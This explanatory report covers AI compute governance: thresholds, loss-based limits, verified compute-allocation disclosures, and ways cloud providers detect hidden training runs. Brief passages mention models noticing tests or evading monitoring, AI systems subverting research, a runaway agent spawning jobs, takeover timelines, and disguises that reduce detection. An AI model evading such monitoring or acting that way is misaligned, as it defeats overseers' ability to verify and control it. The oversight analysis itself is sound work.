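The original case for thresholds was based on the assumption that two models with the same training compute would be roughly equal in ability. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team give several reasons why this has become less true.

Compute used for reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. R1-Zero is a clearer case, because its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning itself. A law that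 counts every FLOP equally treats this training as a small addition to the total.

Distillation can leave compute uncounted, because a small "student" model benefits from the training of the larger "teacher" it imitates. According to Epoch AI, most policies count only the compute used to train the student. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may be very different for frontier models.

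The version of the New York bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but the Biden order did not, and SB 53's definition mentions only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. At phi-4's ratio, the example model's total under the EU rule would be 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. Even the EU rule is hard to apply when models also filter the data, write practice tasks and design the scoring. Reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, also use a lot of compute, and Epoch AI found that the rules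 did not count it.

A model can also become more capable after its training compute has been counted. With a larger inference budget, web access or tools for running code, it can do tasks it could not do before, but its training compute stays the same.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If training efficiency has since improved sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency has only doubled each year, the developer would need about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At either rate, models as capable as those that would have counted as a systemic risk in 2024 can now stay below the threshold.

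Even so, regulators may have reasons to raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Heim and Koessler point out that experience may show models of a certain size to be fairly harmless. As compute gets cheaper, smaller companies also come within reach of a fixed threshold. And a society may learn to defend itself against an ability that was dangerous when it was new. Epoch AI considers better pretraining methods the easier problem, since regulators can update the threshold from time to time, but no single threshold can correct for training methods that bring very different gains per FLOP.

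Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the companies that use the most compute. A threshold can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look, even if it is a poor measure of what each one can do.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Thresholds became harder to defend this way in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Many had used considerably less.

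The disclosure has little effect on the European rule. A model well below 10^26 FLOP can still be above 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that is below both thresholds.

In California, a company that makes one frontier model is a frontier developer, even if its other models are smaller. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, observes that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have passed 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

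But most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. The safety framework covers frontier models, the public report is due when a new one comes out, and developers must report only incidents that involve one. The law would therefore not require a report for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it were among the most capable in the world, though Anthropic may publish one anyway.

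The gap is wider for a company that never trains a larger model. If such a company matched that Claude model with the same compute, it would not count as a frontier developer, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

It is unclear how easily a competitor could do so. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8, a smaller Claude model, learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If that is right, some of its ability came from compute not counted in its own total, and a company without a large teacher model would find it harder to match. Nesov also guesses that the original Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, and that methods discovered since then have made training about three times as efficient. Training an equally capable model would then take around 10^26 FLOP, so any further improvement would put it below the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate how quickly the compute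 needed for a given level of capability can fall from well above the threshold to just below it.

BackslashN worries more about international agreements. Some proposals would slow AI development by monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would even make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that nobody could use them without a monitored cluster. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, 10,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The world has more than a thousand times that many H100-equivalents, so a cluster of this size would be much harder to find than one of the largest data centres. How serious this is depends on which abilities are dangerous and how much compute they take. If the dangerous abilities appear only in models larger than today's, monitoring could still work for some time.

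### Capability tests and company-level rules

The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. Testing would flag the distilled student and the efficient competitor, but not a large, harmless model. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but by the time there is a model to test, its developer may already be using it internally, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it.

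A legal threshold based on tests would also need rules about how to run them, because the same model can pass or fail depending on its token budget, as AISI's experiments showed. Someone would still have to decide which models to test, and compute thresholds now serve that purpose. For a second stage, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users to identify the most widely used ones. They also considered effective compute, which accounts for improvements in methods, but it is much harder to measure. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains alone differ by more than a factor of ten.

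A law could also regulate companies instead of models. Epoch AI suggests this as a way to avoid arguments over which compute belongs to which model. A duty on the whole company could cover a teacher model that it never releases, the student models trained on the teacher's outputs, and the AI agents that do the company's research.

SB 53 takes a step in this direction with its $500 million revenue test, but applies it only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. Revenue alone would be a poor test because it would include large supermarket chains and could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a powerful model before it earns anything. Spending on AI research and development would be a better measure, though companies would have an incentive to move some of it to affiliates or classify it as something else.

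California's SB 27, another of the December bills, would regulate research inside companies much more directly. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the compute that companies devote to AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for such research. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects serious objections to its main provisions. Under the bill, regulators would need to know how a company divides its compute, which they can't learn from a training threshold.

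### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a result of training instead of the amount of compute put into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers track perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the pretraining loss. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

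One milestone Pachocki mentions is finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the limit on loss would still apply, whether people or AI systems found the method.

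OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876. Falling from there to 0.69 would take more than eight years at the old rate but only about 14 months at the new one.

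The new rate comes from less than a year of data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a small amount of test text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because loss is an average per token and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a document, but one company splits it into 20% more tokens. That company's loss per token will be 17% lower, for example 0.75 instead of 0.90. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Companies could solve this part of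 the problem by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but objected to using loss alone, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post.

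| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase adds that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, a much weaker model from nearly three years earlier. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted that comparison, however. Loss has become more informative since then, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

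Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains that a developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. The developer would give up almost nothing by doing this, whereas evading a compute threshold usually means giving up some compute. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

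These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki proposed using loss "and other measurements". Kaplan similarly suggests adding the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up the developer's research. The first two can be measured only once the model is finished, and the third requires records from inside the company. Of all these measures, only compute and a forecast of the loss are available before a training run begins, and so far the laws use only compute.

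## What a developer's compute records show about its research

A compute threshold applies to one training run at a time, so it reveals little about the months of experiments before the run. During those months, a developer can move chips from serving customers to research, or let AI agents run experiments that its staff used to run. Either change can speed up the developer's progress long before it releases a new model without changing its total compute, so an outsider who knows only that total would miss both.

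Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and uses half of them for research. If it raises that share to 70%, research gets 40% more compute without the developer buying any more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, this change alone would speed up software progress by about 16%.

The share of its compute that a developer spends on research can mislead if nobody publishes the total alongside it. A developer that doubles its chips and cuts research from 50% to 40% still gives its researchers 60% more compute. The share can also rise because a developer lost customers and gave the spare chips to its researchers, so a rise isn't always a sign of ambition.

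AI-run experiments add research labour that a headcount does not include. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that running an experiment now takes "almost nothing in human time" but still takes compute. In April 2026 the company described a project in which AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. But if a company does more and more research this way, the increase will show up in its compute records and hardly at all in its timesheets.

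Regular figures from 2025 on would also help settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR over how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from extra research compute.

### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three internal measurements, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. They cover how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

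Anthropic estimated how it had divided its research and development compute during a single week, 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These shares exclude the chips that serve customers. They may also overlap, since AI agents do some safety research, as they did in the April project.

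Anthropic cautions that safety work often needs less compute than work on capabilities. The April project, for example, cost $18,000, less than a five-hundredth of the cost of renting chips for the 100-billion-parameter training run described earlier. A company could therefore have a large and productive safety team that uses few chips. It could also double the share of its compute that goes to safety by running wasteful experiments. The 6% is more useful as a baseline for later figures from Anthropic than as a measure of how seriously the company takes safety.

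The share of compute that a developer reports for safety research also leaves out safety work that isn't research. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced around the time it paused some frontier training. Such monitoring uses compute for safety but isn't safety research, so a company could devote a lot of compute to it and still report a small share for safety research.

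The 12% is harder to interpret, because AI-driven research uses compute both to run the AI agent and to run the experiments it starts. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare 40 versions of a training method. The agent is the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and it processes 30 million tokens while it writes the code and studies the results. That takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 17 hours on one H100 at 10% utilisation. The agent then launches 40 training runs, each on 64 H100s for five hours, for a total of 12,800 H100-hours. The project's "AI-driven" compute is therefore about 750 times larger if the term covers these experiments as well as the agent's own computing.

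Anthropic separately estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate measures work rather than compute, and it covers a later month than the 12% figure. The difference could mean that AI-led projects use less compute than others, or that AI took on more of the research between July and August.

One week can be unrepresentative, especially when a large training run starts or ends. Suppose safety researchers use 6 million chip-hours every week, and everyone else in research uses 94 million while a large run is under way. When the run ends, the others' use falls to 54 million, and safety's share rises from 6% to 10% even though its use hasn't changed. A single week also can't show the trend that would give warning of an acceleration.

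Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the split, and the company dropped METR's planned check of it. The company says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements like these. It expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed, as example limits, reserving some compute for safety work and capping the share available to AI research agents.

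### Compute as a sign of automated research

Six months before Anthropic's disclosure, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Three of them depend on compute.

The most direct signal of research automation is how a developer divides its compute among research activities. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, because AI systems run on chips while they do research, whereas human researchers don't. This signal could be weak, as in the example of the 40 training runs. An agent may use very little inference compared with the experiments it starts, so a developer could automate much of its research before internal inference grew much as a share of its total compute.

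The signal can also appear when nothing has been automated. Dean and Larsen's definition of internal inference includes the practice attempts made during reinforcement learning, so a company that only did more reinforcement learning would seem to be handing more of its research to AI. A useful record has to separate these practice attempts from AI use in research.

Another measure is the capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. If AI systems replace researchers, a company should spend more on compute relative to salaries. But the share can also rise for other reasons. At the four companies that Whitfill and Wu studied, it rose before AI did much of the research.

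The capital share also responds little to added compute at companies that already spend most of their money on chips. A developer that pays $1 billion for researchers and $9 billion for their compute has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles the compute and keeps the same staff, the share rises only to about 95%. The ratio of compute to salaries shows the change much more clearly because it doubles from 9 to 18.

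The remaining measure is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. It tracks progress directly, and a large, sustained improvement could be a sign that AI is finding better methods. But Chan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the cause, since efficiency can also improve when a company simply trains larger models. The measure also doesn't track the best score anyone can reach. The compute needed to get half the answers right on a test could fall sharply while the record stayed at 75%.

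Chan and colleagues think companies could track the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively easily, since much of the information already exists. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both measures and possibly publish only industry totals. Meanwhile, research organisations could estimate the distribution of compute from public sources.

None of the three measures shows whether people still understand and control the research. Two companies could each give half of their research compute to AI agents, even if staff at one review every important result and staff at the other review almost none. Other measures on the list address this, such as the time researchers spend checking AI's work, the share of AI-written output that turns out to have defects, and the number of times AI systems try to subvert the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend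 reading the measures together.

### From a log to a published split

Anthropic's figures describe a single week, and companies have no common method for producing such figures. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed one, called verified compute allocation disclosures. It begins with a log of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

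| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What the job used | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | owner of the job | code and data sets | the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | customer's key or login | model, tokens, usually the transcript | whether the text later feeds into training |
| Internal inference | internal key | model, tokens, usually the transcript | research jobs it launched, and whether the text feeds into training |
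| Monitoring | owner of the job | model, tokens, usually the transcript | the jobs it monitors |

Links between jobs make AI-run research visible. In the example above, the log would connect the agent's 17 chip-hours of inference to the 12,800 chip-hours of experiments. A company could then report both figures to show how much of its research compute AI agents control. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts, so an auditor would know how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

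The company then converts all the chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate matters most when different teams use different chips. Suppose customers use 1,000 TPUv7s and researchers use 2,300 H100s. Research then has 70% of the chips but only 50% of the computing power, at the usual rate of 2.3 H100-equivalents per TPUv7. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

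Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Capability research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports this work. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research.

The company also estimates its idle compute so that an auditor can compare the log with the company's total number of chips. If the log accounts for 80% of the chips and the company reports 7% as idle, the auditor knows to ask about the other 13%.

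Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the split every two weeks, together with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

If capability research really made up a tenth of the compute in that group, the chance of finding at least one such project in a sample of 30 descriptions would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If it made up only 2%, the chance would be about 45% in one report but more than 99% over half a year of reports with fresh samples. Sampling helps only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the work.

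Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the auditor has to establish separately that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips the auditor can't see.

Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs checks on how companies use their compute, even if the plan doesn't mention compute. A rule might, for example, make a company wait before using a new model for its own research. To verify compliance, an auditor must know that none of the company's chips are running the model for that purpose. A rule that requires safety monitoring needs the same checks, because the company could switch the monitoring off on chips that nobody inspects.

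Lifland also objects to plans that only delay training runs. If experiments continue during the delay, better methods accumulate, and the company can use them all at once when it is allowed to train. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a run postponed by a year would achieve as much as one with six times the compute on the original date. A record of experiment compute would show this build-up, which a threshold for training runs would miss.

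### What a slowdown would look like

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two invented splits, one for a company working at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
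| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The full-speed figures are close to what companies have reported. Research with little effect on capability takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%, which is the share Anthropic reported for safety. The classifiers take about a fifth as much compute as serving customers, in line with OpenAI's estimate for monitoring.

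Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capability, so the total for capability falls from 66% to 20%, a factor of 3.3. If research labour stayed the same, software progress would continue at about 58% of its former pace under Greenblatt's formula. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If they supplied all the research labour and it also fell by a factor of 3.3, the pace would drop to 30% of its former level. A company with both human and AI researchers would probably fall between these two figures.

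The slowdown would also be temporary if the company kept adding chips and held research's share of compute constant. If total compute grew fourfold in a year, 20% of the new total would be about 21% more than 66% of the old one. A cap on the share therefore delays research, and someone would have to tighten it regularly to keep research compute steady.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives almost the same answer. Going from 66% to 15% is a reduction by a factor of 4.4, which a company whose compute quadruples each year would make up in about 13 months. The agreement may be partly luck, because this calculation leaves out AI labour. Dean and Larsen think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put stricter and more lasting rules in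 place. They are not very confident in any single detail of their plan.

A company can accept a slowdown more easily if it moves chips to serving customers than if it switches them off. In the example, the company can serve more than twice as many customers, which would raise its revenue. The think tank IFP favours a conditional version, in which regulators would work out which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. Only a company that crossed a threshold would get incentives from regulators to move resources to customers, new applications, or research that makes automation safer.

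The extra revenue is also a drawback, since the company can spend it on more chips. If total compute then grew faster than it otherwise would have, a fixed percentage for research would be a growing amount of compute.

### Where the figures can go wrong

Much research serves both safety and capability. A better way to make a model follow instructions prevents some accidents and also makes the model more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can separate the two exactly. They look for one that experts can apply consistently, that still works when companies reframe their projects, and that would slow progress if a cap were based on it. When in doubt, they would count a project as capability research, because capping a harmless project undermines a slowdown less than leaving a powerful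 one uncapped. They also don't worry about projects that use little compute.

This approach makes a cap harder to evade, but it may hurt safety research. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that also improved capability would have to compete for chips with the company's most profitable research. Managers might cancel it or replace it with a less useful project that clearly falls outside the cap. Westover and Sheffield point to the even simpler rule of counting everything an AI company does as capability research. This would prevent disputes about classification, but the company would lose its incentive to use the remaining compute for safety or to give the public access to its models.

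A company's log does not record the computing it uses elsewhere. The company might, for example, use a parent group's chips or buy answers from another developer's model for its research. Checking every entry in the log would not reveal this, so the audit has to cover contracts and purchases too. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies state in each report that they are not doing capability research on outside compute.

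Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the split secret. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in capability research that a large training run has begun. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, which would reduce this problem. But Dean and Larsen want the figures to be public so that competitors can see that a company has slowed down and feel able to do the same. Lifland considers publication desirable but less essential than verification.

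A company may also classify its work misleadingly. Executives could lie, or employees could hide a project from them. Often this wouldn't take a lie, because teams under a cap have a reason to describe borderline projects in whatever way lets them keep their chips. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties. They expect a chief executive and board to check the figures much more carefully if they are liable for them.

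Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it matters little for a company that reports 64% for capability research. For one that reports 15%, the true figure could be 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows. In the full-speed example, the 4% for research with little effect on capability is smaller than the error.

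## What outside observers and unusual usage can reveal

A developer's published figures are based on a log it keeps, even if an auditor checks that log. Other evidence doesn't depend on the log. Analysts can estimate a company's capacity from its electricity use and spending, and a cloud provider can see much of what its customers do with rented chips. Inside a company, unusual consumption can be the first sign that its chips are doing work nobody requested.

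### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI said its power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, as described earlier. A simplified version of the calculation includes only two kinds of chip.

An H100 or H200 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server. A newer GB200 draws 1,833 watts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, for totals of 1,453 and 2,090 watts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 148 H100s and H200s for every 100 GB200s. Together, these 248 chips draw 148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 = 424,000 watts and provide 148 + 253 = 401 H100-equivalents, or about 946 per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts supports 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100 chips, gives a median of 1.74 million.

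The table shows how far the simplified result moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Result (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 gigawatts | 50 megawatts either way | 1.75 to 1.84 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 10% too high to 20% too low | 1.62 to 2.16 million |
| Other computing equipment | adds 0% to 35% | 1.52 to 2.05 million |
| Delay between the sale of a chip and its first use | half a quarter to two quarters | 1.49 to 2.08 million |
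| The figure covers whole buildings, including cooling | divide by 1.1 to 1.7 | 1.06 to 1.63 million |

Epoch AI gives the last possibility only a 10% chance, partly because it would leave OpenAI with surprisingly few chips. Together, these uncertainties account for the 90% range given earlier, 1.25 to 2.19 million.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time suggests 1.64 million H100-equivalents. This is encouragingly close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, however, the estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100-equivalents, about a third more than the 384,000 based on power.

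Epoch AI has to start its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity from a leaked memo in which OpenAI put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to distort a competitor's number, so records of individual data centres matter more. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is plausible. Its cloud bill fits less well, since it was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

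Google's compute is even harder to break down. The company says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI points out that this half includes businesses using Google's own Gemini models as well as outside customers. Nobody outside Google can say exactly how much of that half to credit to Google DeepMind.

### What a cloud provider sees

An estimate of computing capacity does not show what the chips are doing, but the company that rents them out knows more about how they are used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could help enforce AI rules using information they mostly already have.

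Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and they are hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment running, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

A provider can use the billing records to estimate a customer's compute as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT, by multiplying chip-time by peak speed and utilisation. A customer using 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation could do about 10^26 FLOP. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can assume 100%, which gives an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers send such totals for each customer to the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors, twice a year.

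Providers could also act before a customer reaches a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for warnings when a customer's chip-hours pass set fractions of that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and each provider issues a warning at half of it. A customer that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three providers reaches 1.2 × 10^26 without triggering any warning. The providers would have to pool their records to detect this.

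This kind of oversight is also weaker for a company such as Google or Meta, which owns most of its data centres. The provider and the developer belong to the same business, so the billing records are not independent.

### Telling training from inference

A customer's total compute only sets an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer could use the same chips to answer users' questions during the 90 days. To find out more, the provider has to distinguish training from inference.

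In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle, often about once a second. They calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power. Requests from users arrive irregularly, so inference has no such regular cycle. A training cluster also sends a lot of data between its own machines and little to the internet.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from experiments in which classifiers recognised AI workloads with about 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody had tried to hide anything. Three later studies go further. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,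 Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter on a whole facility's power supply.

| Study | Readings | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | once a second | about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy for training against everything else |
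| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million a second, for 5 seconds | 930 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy for training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 20 a second, for 5 minutes | simulated data centres | at least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Built-in sensors need no new equipment, but the operator's software passes on the readings and could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result depends on tamper-resistant hardware. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors need physical access to the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, running models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, while frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips.

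A facility meter would be the easiest to install and would need only two readings a second, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference power and have not checked it against a real data centre. Disguising training makes it harder to detect, but usually also slower or less efficient. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, disguise reduced detection accuracy to between 43% and 87%.

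Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would not let a regulator separate capability research from ordinary business. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses inference to generate practice attempts for training, and a rule might allow a small fine-tuning job even though it is training.

### Why most alarms can be false

Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead a provider to report an innocent customer. The newer classifiers make fewer errors, but the problem remains because hidden training is probably rare.

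Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else when tested on undisguised and disguised work together. Suppose a provider applies it to 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of the declarations are false. The classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 306 of the 9,990 correctly declared jobs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

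Billing records can greatly improve these odds. If only 100 of the jobs use enough chips to matter, and all ten false declarations are among them, the provider can ignore the rest. The classifier then flags the same ten jobs and about three honest ones, so 78% of its alarms are correct. The improvement comes from applying the same classifier where hidden training is more common. The real error rate could still be higher, since a commercial cloud runs many kinds of work that the researchers never tested.

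More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A facility meter that checks for hidden training every five minutes does so 288 times a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms a day at a data centre that does no hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut the false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days. This helps with random noise but less with legitimate work that follows a regular cycle. Processing a large batch of documents can produce a cycle like that of training, and so can the circuits that regulate a chip's power.

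### Unusual usage inside an organisation

An organisation that monitors its own chips knows what work it expects, so it can compare actual use with a baseline, which should be adjusted for the amount of work. The freight company from the earlier example needs about 13 hours of one card's time to read 40,000 pages. Using 20 hours would be normal on a day with 60,000 pages, since the time per page is about the same, but somebody should investigate if the company uses that much on a day with 40,000.

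| Possible cause | What else the records might show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | pages, requests or customers rise in step with chip-hours |
| Faulty code | the same job repeats, starting soon after a software change |
| Stolen access | logins from new places, or rentals that nobody ordered |
| Cryptocurrency mining | steady load at all hours with no matching output |
| Runaway AI agent | one task keeps starting new jobs or requests |

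These signs only suggest where to look. A new customer who sends longer documents would also raise the time per page, for example.

A sudden spike in computing use is easier to detect than a small, steady diversion. Suppose the freight company's time per page normally varies by about 10% from day to day, and somebody starts diverting 5% of its computing. Daily alerts would miss the diversion because its effect is smaller than the ordinary variation. If the days are independent, the average over 100 days varies by only about 1%, so the diversion stands out clearly in that average.

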